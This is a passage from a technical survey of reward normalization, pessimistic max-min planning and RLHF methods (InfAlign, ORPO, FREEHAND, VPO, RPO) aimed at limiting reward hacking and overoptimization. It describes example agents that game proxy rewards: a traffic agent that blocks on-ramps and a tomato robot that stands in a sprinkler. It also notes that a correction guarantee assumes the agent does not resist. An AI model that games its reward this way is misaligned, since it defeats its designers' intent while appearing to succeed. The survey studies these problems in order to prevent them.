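The worst available policy now affects the choice too. Suppose the robot could drive into a pond, which earns 0 under r1, −1,000 under r2 and −20 under r3. The range of returns under r2 grows from 5 to 1,004, so the shortcut's proportional regret there drops from 1 to 0.005. If the robot has to pick a single route, it takes the shortcut, whose largest proportional regret is now 0.5. Adding the pond as an option therefore leads the robot to cross terrain that may be harmful, even though the crossing is as risky as before.

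Proportional regret always lies between 0 and 1, so it allows statements about all reward functions at once. With ordinary regret, such statements would fail if someone multiplied a reward by a large number. Turner proves that if the set contains a reward function and its negative, in any units and with any constant added, every policy has a proportional regret of at least 1/2 under one of the two, unless all policies are equally good under that reward. This is because negating the reward turns a proportional regret of x into 1 − x, and one of those two numbers is at least 1/2.

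The outlook is better if a person can correct the agent later. Suppose the agent stays in states from which it can always get back to its starting state within k steps, and after t steps a supervisor switches it to the optimal policy for the true reward. Turner shows that the agent's proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k) under every reward function. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and t + k = 20, the bound is about 0.18. It assumes that the supervisor can install any policy and that the agent doesn't resist.

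### Quantiles under the reference policy

If a reference policy's outcomes vary, normalization can use more than their average. Their spread can set the unit, for instance through the standard deviation, or their order can replace the reward scale altogether. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the order for language models. It scores a response by the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that have a lower reward, counting ties as half. This score, called the calibrated reward, is essentially the response's quantile under the reference policy.

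They had one reward model instead of a set of hypotheses, but its scale differed between prompts. For each of 10 prompts, they plotted the rewards of 100 responses against their ranks, and the relationship changed from prompt to prompt. On helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, training with calibrated rewards gave a better trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model than existing methods did. On summarization, it did about as well as the best of them.

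A quantile stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the reward, including shifts, positive multiples, logarithms and cubes. The reference policy's average quantile is always 1/2, because a response is as likely to score above another from the same policy as below it. Max-min planning on average quantiles can therefore guarantee an average of at least 1/2 under every hypothesis if the agent can choose the reference policy.

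But the quantile doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another, so this guarantee is weaker than it looks. Suppose the reference earns 10 in nine runs out of ten and −1,000 in the tenth, for an average of −91. A new policy earns 11 in eight runs out of ten and −1,000 in the other two. Its average quantile is 0.81, well above 1/2, but its average return is −191. The quantiles would be the same if the bad outcome were 9 instead of −1,000.

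Quantiles stay the same when every return is replaced by its cube or logarithm. Unlike a shift or a change of unit, these transformations can change preferences between gambles, so quantiles treat some hypotheses with different optimal policies as equivalent. Quantiles make more sense when a reward model reliably predicts only which of two responses is better.

Quantiles also can't distinguish outcomes that beat everything the reference does. If the reference always takes the ordinary road and gets the same return each time, the fast road and the bridge both score 1 under every hypothesis. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 reference responses per prompt, so by their error bound, all estimated quantiles for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones with 95% probability.

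A designer can give bad outcomes more weight by transforming the quantiles afterward. To protect against attackers who keep sampling until they get a harmful response, Balashankar and colleagues used a function that falls steeply at low quantiles. It raised the win rate by up to 5% when they compared the worst of four responses from each model. But the designer picks this function, and it gives a low quantile the same value whether the outcome is a nuisance or a disaster.

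Binois and colleagues used ranks for a similar reason. They observed that taking the logarithm of one objective can move the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution without changing which designs are better on that objective. They replaced each design's value on an objective with its rank among all designs. This removed the effect but made the result depend on how they sampled the designs. In the language-model version, the reference policy does the sampling, so its frequent behaviors have a large influence on the scale.

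The table compares the main options.

| Score | Unchanged by | Needs | Breaks when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return divided by the reference's return | Changes of unit | Positive returns and a meaningful zero | The reference's return is zero or negative |
| Gain divided by the gap to the optimum | Changes of unit and zero | The best return under every hypothesis | The reference is optimal or nearly so, or a new option widens a gap |
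| Proportional regret | Changes of unit and zero | The best and worst returns under every hypothesis | A terrible option makes the other differences look small |
| Quantile under the reference | Any strictly increasing transformation | Many samples from a reference whose outcomes vary | The size of a loss matters, or several policies beat every sample |

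## Standardizing rewards under the reference policy

The spread of the reference policy's rewards can also serve as a hypothesis's unit. Suppose we scale the occupancy measure to sum to 1, so that μ_π(s, a) is the share of discounted time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. A policy's return is then its average reward, weighted by those shares. To standardize a hypothesis r, we subtract the reference's average reward and divide by the standard deviation σ of its step-by-step rewards:

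z(s, a) = [r(s, a) − J(π_ref; r)] / σ

The standardized reward z has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, regardless of r's original zero point and unit. A policy's return under z is its gain over the reference, measured in standard deviations.

Computing σ requires no planning, and σ stays the same when new options appear, unlike the gap to the optimum. Dividing by σ also preserves the size of a loss in z, which a quantile would not. But this only works if rewards vary under the reference policy. If that policy has a robot always wait in the same cell, the robot gets the same reward at every step, so σ is 0 under every hypothesis and we can't divide by it.

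### From a worst case to a penalty

Suppose we know nothing else about the true reward, so the set contains every standardized hypothesis. Let L = μ_π/μ_ref be the density ratio, which is how many times more often the policy visits a state-action pair than the reference does. Since z averages 0 under the reference, the policy's return is

J(π; z) = Σ μ_ref (L − 1) z

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how negative this sum can be. Because z has variance 1, the return is at least −√χ², where

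χ² = Σ μ_ref (L − 1)² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference. The hypothesis z = −(L − 1)/√χ² reaches this limit, so the worst case is exactly −√χ². It gives low rewards wherever the policy goes more often than the reference and high rewards wherever it goes less often.

After normalization, the worst case acts as a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The set contains the negative of every hypothesis, so only imitating the reference is safe, as in the earlier example where the set held all weight vectors of length 1. The penalty in that example was the plain distance between feature counts, whereas here each squared difference is divided by the reference's share of visits, so a departure is penalized more heavily in places the reference seldom visits.

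Suppose a policy splits its time equally between dirt and mud, while the reference policy spends 90% of its time on dirt and 10% on mud. With only two cells, the mean and variance fix the rewards except for their signs. One hypothesis gives 1/3 for dirt and −3 for mud, and the other gives −1/3 for dirt and 3 for mud. The policy's worst return is (1/3 − 3)/2, a penalty of 4/3. If the reference policy spends only 1% of its time on mud, the penalty rises to about 4.9.

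Most of that increase comes from the unit, σ, which falls from 0.3 to about 0.1 because the reference encounters mud less often. If mud is worth 1 less than dirt, the policy's raw loss compared with the reference only goes from 0.4 to 0.49. A large penalty makes sense if a careful demonstrator avoided mud for a good reason, but not if the training map just happened to have little mud.

### Costs, quantilizers and bounded rewards

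Other ways of normalizing lead to other penalties. Suppose the hypotheses are costs that are never negative, and we scale each one to average 1 under the reference. The worst hypothesis puts all its cost on the pair with the largest density ratio, so the policy's worst average cost equals that ratio. In the dirt and mud example, the ratio is 5 with the first reference and 50 with the second. Dividing by the reference's return works here because a cost of zero means the same thing under every hypothesis.

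This normalization explains the guarantee of quantilizers. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, announced Jessica Taylor's proposal of quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. A quantilizer ranks a reference policy's possible actions by the proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, using the reference's relative probabilities. Its density ratio to the reference is therefore at most 1/q. For any cost the proxy leaves out, the quantilizer's average is at most 1/q times the reference's. No other policy with the same limit on its density ratio gets a higher average proxy reward.

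MIRI's example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose ordinary traders do an average of $100 of damage that the proxy ignores. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then does at most $1,000 of such damage on average. This bound assumes that the proxy leaves out only costs. If it could also leave out benefits, and both could be arbitrarily large, imitation would again be the only safe choice.

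We could also scale each hypothesis so that its lowest possible reward is 0 and its highest is 1. The worst-case loss is then the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |μ_π − μ_ref| and never exceeds 1. But if a hypothesis has one terrible state, its unit becomes very large and its other reward differences look small. The pond caused the same problem for proportional regret.

The table shows the penalties for a policy that spends half its time on mud, as the reference policy spends less time there. One of these penalties is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which language model developers commonly use. It equals the policy's highest average cost over all cost functions whose exponential averages 1 under the reference.

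| Hypotheses allowed | Penalty | 10% mud | 1% mud | 0.1% mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0 and variance 1 | √χ² | 1.33 | 4.92 | 15.8 |
| Nonnegative costs with mean 1 | Largest density ratio | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Costs whose exponentials average 1 | KL divergence | 0.51 | 1.61 | 2.76 |
| Rewards from 0 to 1 | Total variation | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The choice of normalization therefore determines how strongly an agent avoids what the reference rarely does.

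### Correlated proxies

A set with every standardized hypothesis is too pessimistic if the designer has written a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers usually imagine a typical range of behavior and write a reward that works well for it. They therefore require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. If p is the standardized proxy and z the standardized true reward, the correlation is

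ρ = Σ μ_ref p z

(The papers on this topic call it r.) Away from the reference's usual behavior, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

One of their test environments is a traffic simulator in which the agent controls a few cars among human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is based on commute time. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

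Laidlaw and colleagues also use the reference policy to define reward hacking. A definition has to exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, and specify how bad the result must be. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy gets a lower true return than the reference. A mediocre policy that still beats the reference doesn't count as reward hacking, so a policy can easily avoid the classification if the reference is poor.

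Their main theorem limits how far the proxy can mislead. The difference p − ρz has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference, so by Cauchy-Schwarz its average under π is at most √(1 − ρ²) √χ². Rearranging gives

J(π; z) ≥ (1/ρ) [ J(π; p) − √(1 − ρ²) √χ² ]

The agent can't observe the left side, but it can maximize the right side, which is the proxy return minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The penalty shrinks as the correlation grows. Despite the factor 1/ρ, a worse proxy lowers the maximum improvement that the bound can guarantee for a given χ². Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ. The multiplier on √χ² is 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

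The bound is not always useful. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves on the reference under both rewards, but no policy makes the bound positive. They also construct environments where maximizing the bound gives the best policy under the true reward.

### Penalizing visits or penalizing actions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model using a reward model learned from human preferences. They usually add a KL penalty that compares the new policy's action choices with the reference policy's in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), instead penalizes differences in which state-action pairs the two policies visit.

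The distinction matters in long tasks because small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of divergences, penalties on action choices can't guarantee an improvement in the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

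They tested the penalties in five environments: traffic, glucose control, a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, a chatbot, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The chatbot's proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. In the tomato grid, the proxy gives the robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The table shows the median true return over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

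| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the reference policy in every environment. With the χ² penalty on visits, it beat the reference policy in all five, while the KL penalty on actions made little difference in the pandemic and glucose tasks. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true return, which a designer normally can't do.

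### The exact worst case over correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply max-min planning to the same setting. Their hypotheses are all the standardized rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy. They solve for the worst one with Lagrange multipliers, but we can reach the same result by splitting each hypothesis into two parts:

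z = ρp + √(1 − ρ²) w

Here w has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with p under the reference policy. The first part contributes ρg to the policy's return, where g = J(π; p) is its return under the standardized proxy. The second part is unknown, so we need its worst case.

If w could be any standardized reward, its worst case would be −√χ². But w can't follow the part of L − 1 that is proportional to the proxy. That part accounts for g² of χ², which leaves −√(χ² − g²). The agent therefore maximizes

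ρg − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − g²)

The penalty no longer applies to the whole departure from the reference, only to the part that the proxy doesn't explain.

Suppose the reference policy spends 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 of its time in three cells, the standardized proxy gives those cells rewards of 1, −1 and −1, and ρ = 0.8. Only two hypotheses satisfy the conditions. Hypothesis A gives the cells rewards of about 0.8, 0.05 and −1.65, and hypothesis B swaps the last two. The table compares the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues with the exact worst case.

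| Policy's shares | Proxy return g | √χ² | Earlier bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| (0.65, 0.175, 0.175) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −0.42 |

The last policy has the same proxy return as the reference because it only moves time from the third cell to the second, which has the same proxy reward. But the two cells' true rewards may differ, so the policy could lose 0.42 in true return.

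The two objectives rank the other two policies differently. The first policy spends no time in the third cell but keeps its time in the second unchanged, a difference that the proxy doesn't justify. The second policy takes time equally from both cells with low proxy rewards, so the proxy justifies its whole departure from the reference policy. The second policy does better in the exact worst case, despite its lower proxy return.

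For a given ρ, however, the two formulas are positive for the same policies. Squaring shows that both require g > √(1 − ρ²) √χ². The ratio g/√χ² is the correlation, under the reference, between the density ratio and the proxy, so an agent can guarantee an improvement only if that correlation squared, plus ρ², exceeds 1. The correlation must be above 0.6 when ρ = 0.8 and above 0.95 when ρ = 0.3, so with a weak proxy, an improvement is guaranteed only if the policy's changes match the proxy almost exactly.

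### What the fixed mean and variance assume

Liu and colleagues normalize the hypotheses by giving them all the same mean M and standard deviation V under the reference policy, and say that this loses no generality. They are right, but only because all the hypotheses share the two constants. In their objective, V therefore multiplies every policy's worst case and M is added to it, so neither changes the ranking of the policies.

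If we multiplied only hypothesis B by 10, hypothesis A would set the worst case for the first two policies in the table. The policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) would then win, 0.61 to 0.24, as when rescaling r2 made the delivery robot switch to the bridge.

The guarantee is also expressed in the shared unit. A worst case of 0.19 means a gain of at least 0.19 standard deviations of the true reward, measured along the reference's path. Converting this to the designer's own units requires multiplying by the true reward's σ, which the agent doesn't know. A positive guarantee still means an improvement, but the improvement may be too small to matter if the true reward hardly varies during the reference's usual behavior.

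### Places the reference never visits

If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, the pair's reward has no effect on the mean, the variance or the correlation. A hypothesis can therefore give it any value, however low, so the worst case for a policy that visits the pair is unbounded. Both guarantees apply only to policies that stay within the pairs the reference visits. The agent will avoid unfamiliar dangers, but also the unexpected pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned.

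In their experiments, Liu and colleagues left unvisited pairs out of the worst-case return and reported separately how much time each policy spent there. Otherwise, any policy with even one such pair would have had an unlimited loss. This makes the reported worst cases more favorable than the theory's.

### Experiments with max-min training

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments, with five training runs in each. They compared max-min training with ORPO and with ORPO*, a version of ORPO that spends more effort on estimating density ratios. The table shows the worst-case returns, on a scale where the reference scores 0, and the raw true returns. (The reference's true returns differ from those in the earlier table, so the two tables aren't directly comparable.)

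| Environment | ρ | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True, reference | True, ORPO | True, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (true returns in thousands) | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
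| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Its true return also exceeded the reference policy's in all five, whereas ORPO's fell below it in the pandemic task. But ORPO had the higher true return for traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot. For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging five small reward models, which gave a true return of 16.12, lower than either method's.

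The tomato result is less clear when we include ORPO*, whose worst case was −1.09. Liu and colleagues argue that max-min training is still more robust because its policy spent about 0.001% of its time in pairs the reference never visited, compared with 0.003% for ORPO*. This would outweigh the difference in the reported worst cases only if the lowest possible reward were below about −13,500 standard deviations.

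Every max-min policy scored below 0 in its worst case, although the reference scores 0 by definition. An exact solution could not score below 0, because it could always copy the reference. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, training even started from the reference's network. The trained policies improved on ORPO but did not achieve the guarantee that motivates the method.

Results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation, ρ. Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for all nine in every environment except the chatbot. In 23 of those 36 cases, the max-min policy had a lower true return than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by the definition above. In the traffic task, only the policies trained with ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4 beat the reference policy.

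They selected ρ by the estimated worst case, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. But each value of ρ defines a different set of hypotheses, so the worst cases aren't directly comparable. For future work, they suggest either estimating ρ from a sample of state-action pairs with known true rewards or minimizing the largest regret over the possible values of ρ.

### Hypotheses built from known features

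Liu and colleagues also tested a linear version, in which every hypothesis is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. As in Syed and Schapire's game, knowing the sign of each weight makes it easier to guarantee an improvement. When the hypotheses used the proxy's features, the linear policy's worst case was 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, compared with −0.06 and −1.11 for the general max-min policy.

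The linear policy's advantage shrank when the worst case used the true reward's features, some of which were absent from its training. The true reward replaced speed with commute time in the traffic task and added political cost in the pandemic task. The linear policy's worst case fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic task, while the general policy's stayed at −0.06 and −1.11. The general policy's worst case was now better in traffic, but the linear policy's was still better in the pandemic task. The linear policy also had the higher true return in both tasks, at −675 and −9.90.

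When hypotheses are linear, a designer can interpret the binding hypothesis by looking at its weights. In the traffic task, the binding hypothesis for the general max-min policy had nearly all its weight on headway, the distance between cars. Liu and colleagues suggest using such weights to find the parts of a proxy that need revision.

They also drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels and evaluated the trained policies on them. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the general max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlation levels, although the linear policy did better at some levels.

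### Changing the reference

The main results in both papers use one reference policy per environment. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reference policies include imitations of simulated human drivers and of a standard insulin controller. The reference policy for the tomato grid takes 10% of its actions at random, which leaves room for improvement. These results don't show how much the trained policies would change with a different reference.

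The three-cell example suggests the effect could be large. Suppose the reference policy's shares are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) instead of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The proxy (1, −1, −1) still has mean 0 and variance 1, and we keep ρ at 0.8.

| Policy's shares | Worst case with the old reference | Worst case with the new reference |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| (0.65, 0.175, 0.175) | 0.24 | 0.02 |
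| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | −0.32 |

The first two policies change places. The new reference spends little time in the third cell, so a hypothesis can now give that cell a reward of about −2.5 and still have variance 1. A policy that spends 17.5% of its time in that cell loses nearly all of its guaranteed gain. The old reference could lose 0.32, even though it has the same proxy return as the new one.

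## Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn a reward function by asking people which of two answers to a prompt they prefer. These comparisons do not determine where the reward's zero lies.

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

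If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, people prefer the first 88% of the time, and the probability is the same if the rewards are 103 and 101. People only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant c(x) to the rewards for each prompt x doesn't change how well the reward function fits the data.

The comparisons do fix the unit. If we multiplied both rewards by 10, the gap of 2 would become 20, and the model would predict near-unanimous agreement instead of 88%. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of being chosen by e, about 2.7. So if the model correctly describes how noisy people's choices are, learned rewards share a unit, and subtraction is enough to make them comparable.

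### The minimum over an ensemble

A reward model trained on limited data can give misleadingly high rewards to answers unlike any in the data, and a language model trained against it will then produce those answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, attribute this overoptimization to uncertainty about such answers. One defense is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons and use the lowest score they give an answer as its reward.

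Suppose people have compared answers a and b but never a third answer, c. Two reward models agree about a and b but disagree about c:

| Reward | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Second model | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Lowest | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Second model + 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Lowest after the shift | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With the original numbers, ranking the answers by their lowest score puts a first. Adding 10 to the second model's scores doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, but the first model now gives the lowest score for every answer, so c ranks first. The second model's relatively low score for c no longer affects the ranking. Nothing in training prevents such a shift, and its direction can vary from prompt to prompt. As before, averaging the scores avoids the problem.

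Developers have to center the members before using the minimum. They can sample answers to each prompt from a reference policy and subtract each member's average reward for those answers. They can also center the members during training by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂) for each compared pair. Since the comparisons don't determine c(x), the penalty alone sets it, and the average reward of the compared answers becomes zero for each prompt. The reference policy is then, in effect, whatever produced those answers.

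Subtracting one overall average per member is enough only if the minimum applies to a policy's total return over all prompts, because then only the average of c(x) matters. If the ensemble takes a minimum for each answer, a member that is 10 too high on one prompt and 10 too low on another still distorts the minimum, even though its overall average is right.

Taking the minimum separately for each answer also loses the guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference, just as the step-by-step version of inverse reward design did. Suppose the reference gives answer a 80% of the time and answer c 20% of the time. Its average reward is 1.4 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. After centering, the lowest score across the two models is −0.4 for a and −3.2 for c, so the agent always chooses a. If the first model is right, the agent does 0.4 worse than the reference.

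### FREEHAND

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) takes the minimum over whole policies instead. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, starts from a fixed set of N comparisons, each between one trajectory drawn from a distribution μ₀ and another drawn from μ₁. The reward can depend on the whole trajectory, which suits language models because people usually judge an answer as a whole.

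FREEHAND first finds the reward function r̂ under which the recorded preferences are most likely. It then forms a confidence set of reward hypotheses, which contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance ζ of r̂'s. Finally, it picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a reference across this set.

Zhan and colleagues explain that they need to subtract the reference policy's return because the confidence set limits only the difference in reward between two trajectories, not the reward of either one. If r is in the set, so is r minus any constant, provided the class of reward functions allows it. In that case, every policy's worst-case return would be minus infinity without the subtraction.

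The assumption that all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum doesn't solve the problem by itself. A plain minimum would shift each hypothesis down until its worst answer had a reward of 0. In the example, the second hypothesis would become (4, 3, 0), while the first would stay at (1, 0, 3). The best policy would then be to choose a and c with equal probability, which gives a worst-case expected reward of 2. Half the time, the agent would give an answer that nobody had evaluated.

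Subtracting a reference's return gives the following gains:

| Reference | Hypothesis | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 3) | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| a | (1, 0, −3) | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| c | (1, 0, 3) | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| c | (1, 0, −3) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

With a as the reference, c could lose 4, so the agent picks a. With c as the reference, a could lose 2 and b could lose 3, so the agent picks c, even though the comparisons and hypotheses have not changed. An agent that started with an untested answer would keep giving it, because the data never show that anything else is better.

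Suppose the reference policy gives a 70% of the time, b 10% and c 20%. The max-min policy gives a 80% of the time and c 20%, with a guaranteed gain of 0.1. It moves all of b's probability to a, which the comparisons support. It leaves c's probability unchanged because giving c more often would lower the gain under the second hypothesis, and giving it less often would lower it under the first.

Zhan and colleagues call FREEHAND's similarity to Cheng and colleagues' relative pessimism superficial, since FREEHAND subtracts the reference policy's return because of what comparisons can measure, not for robustness. But FREEHAND has the same guarantee of matching its reference policy, as long as the agent can copy that policy and the confidence set contains the true reward.

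### Coverage relative to the reference

How well FREEHAND competes with a better policy depends on a coverage coefficient. For a hypothesis r and two trajectories, let e_r be the true difference in reward minus the difference according to r. The coefficient for a target policy π_tar is

C = max over r of [ average of e_r for pairs from π_tar and π_ref ] / [ root mean square of e_r for pairs from μ₀ and μ₁ ]

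or 0 if that is negative. The denominator is the hypothesis's typical error on the kinds of pairs that people compared. The numerator is its error on the comparison the planner cares about, which is between the target and the reference.

With high probability, FREEHAND's policy falls short of the target by at most a constant times

C κ √(log(M/δ) / N)

where M measures the complexity of the class of reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible reward differences. In the Bradley-Terry model it is about 150 if rewards can differ by up to 5, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. When one answer is much better, nearly everyone prefers it, so the choices reveal little about how much better it is.

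In the example, both hypotheses are exactly right about a and b, so the denominator is 0. With a as the reference, the coefficient for the target a is also 0, and FREEHAND is guaranteed to do at least as well as a. With c as the reference, the two hypotheses differ by 6 on how a compares with c. If the second is true, the coefficient for a is infinite because the data don't cover that comparison, even though they cover a well.

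For this reason, Zhan and colleagues generally recommend using μ₁, one of the two distributions that produced the data, as the reference. The policy then does at least as well as the behavior in the data. C is also at most the square root of the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target to its probability under μ₀, so the bound is finite whenever the data contain everything the target does.

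These ratios can be very large because they apply to whole trajectories. If the target policy takes each recorded action twice as often as it was taken in the data, the ratio after 20 steps can be 2²⁰, or about a million. Standard offline reinforcement learning, where the agent sees a reward at every step, only needs a bound on the ratio for individual steps. Zhan and colleagues prove that this weaker condition isn't enough here, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for each step. In some cases that satisfy it, no algorithm gets close to the best policy, however many comparisons it has.

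An extension of FREEHAND to unknown dynamics takes the minimum over transition models as well as rewards. The reference's return comes from real trajectories, so it doesn't vary with the transition model. This resembles the easy case of Petrik and colleagues' problem, where the planner already knows what happens under the current policy.

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan studied the linear-reward version earlier in 2023. Their hypotheses are the weight vectors in an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood estimate, whose shape depends on the feature differences in the data. Their coverage coefficient measures the distance between the average features of the reference policy and those of the target policy, with more weight on directions where the compared answers differed little.

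Suppose answer a has features (1, 2) and b has features (1, 1), and the data compare only these two. Every recorded difference is (0, 1) or its negative, so the data carry no information about the first weight. The coefficient is infinite if we measure a from the zero vector, because the result then depends on that weight. If we measure a from b instead, the first feature cancels and the coefficient is 1. Zhan and colleagues show that their bound reproduces the earlier result for linear rewards, up to logarithmic factors.

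### Pessimism as an extra term in the loss

FREEHAND's last step is computationally hard in general, and nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of comparisons. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) presents a form of the same idea, called VPO, that language model developers can use.

It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO assumes that the trained model should maximize its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the initial model, π₀. (Papers usually call π₀ the reference policy, but here it only anchors the penalty.) For a given reward r, the best policy is

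π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore replace the reward with the first term and train the language model directly to make the recorded preferences likely.

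VPO adds pessimism by choosing the reward function that minimizes

(negative log-likelihood of the comparisons) + α · (best value achievable under r)

Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, this favors those with lower expected returns. But the minimization has no solution as it stands, because subtracting a constant from r lowers the second term without affecting the first, so the objective can be lowered without limit. Cen and colleagues solve this by requiring every reward function to average zero under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, which serves as the reference policy.

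This requirement also makes the second term easy to compute. For each prompt, the best value under r, including the KL penalty, is β log Z(x). Measured relative to the calibration policy, it is the average of β log Z(x) − r(x, y) over answers y from that policy. By the formula for the reward, this equals

−β · average over y from π_cal of log [π_r(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The unknown Z(x) has disappeared. Since π₀ is fixed, VPO's loss is DPO's loss plus a single new term:

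−αβ · average over y from π_cal of log π(y | x)

The new term is smaller when the model gives higher probability to the calibration policy's answers. Up to a constant, it is αβ times the KL divergence of π_cal from the model, so pessimism about value pulls the model toward the calibration policy.

We can check this on the example, with β = 1 and an initial model that gives the three answers equal probability. The table shows the best value under each hypothesis.

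| Hypothesis | Best value relative to a | Best value relative to c | Resulting probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 3) | 1.07 | −0.93 | 0.84 |
| (1, 0, −3) | −0.77 | 3.23 | 0.01 |

The hypotheses fit the comparisons equally well, so VPO picks the one with the lower value. If the calibration policy always gives a, VPO picks the second hypothesis, and the model almost never gives c. If the calibration policy always gives c, VPO picks the first, and the model gives c 84% of the time.

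Cen and colleagues also show that the result is equivalent to max-min planning. VPO's policy has the best worst case over a set of reward functions that fit the data well enough. The size of this set depends on α and on the policy, but the set never has to be constructed. For linear rewards, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The constant grows with the distance between the average features of the trained policy and those of the calibration policy, which again favors a calibration policy close to the data.

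### How a baseline becomes supervised fine-tuning

Liu, Lu and colleagues independently developed a similar method at about the same time. They start from the max-min problem and subtract the return of a "baseline policy", citing FREEHAND's reason that comparisons reveal only differences. In place of a confidence set, they let an adversary choose any reward function but charge it for fitting the comparisons poorly. Under mild conditions, they can swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. The same algebra then turns the baseline's return into a term like VPO's:

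−ηβ · average over y from the baseline of log π(y | x)

where η sets the strength. For the baseline, they use the preferred answers in the dataset. The term is then the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They call the method regularized preference optimization, or RPO (it is unrelated to ORPO). RPO needs almost no extra computation because DPO already calculates the log-probabilities of the preferred answers.

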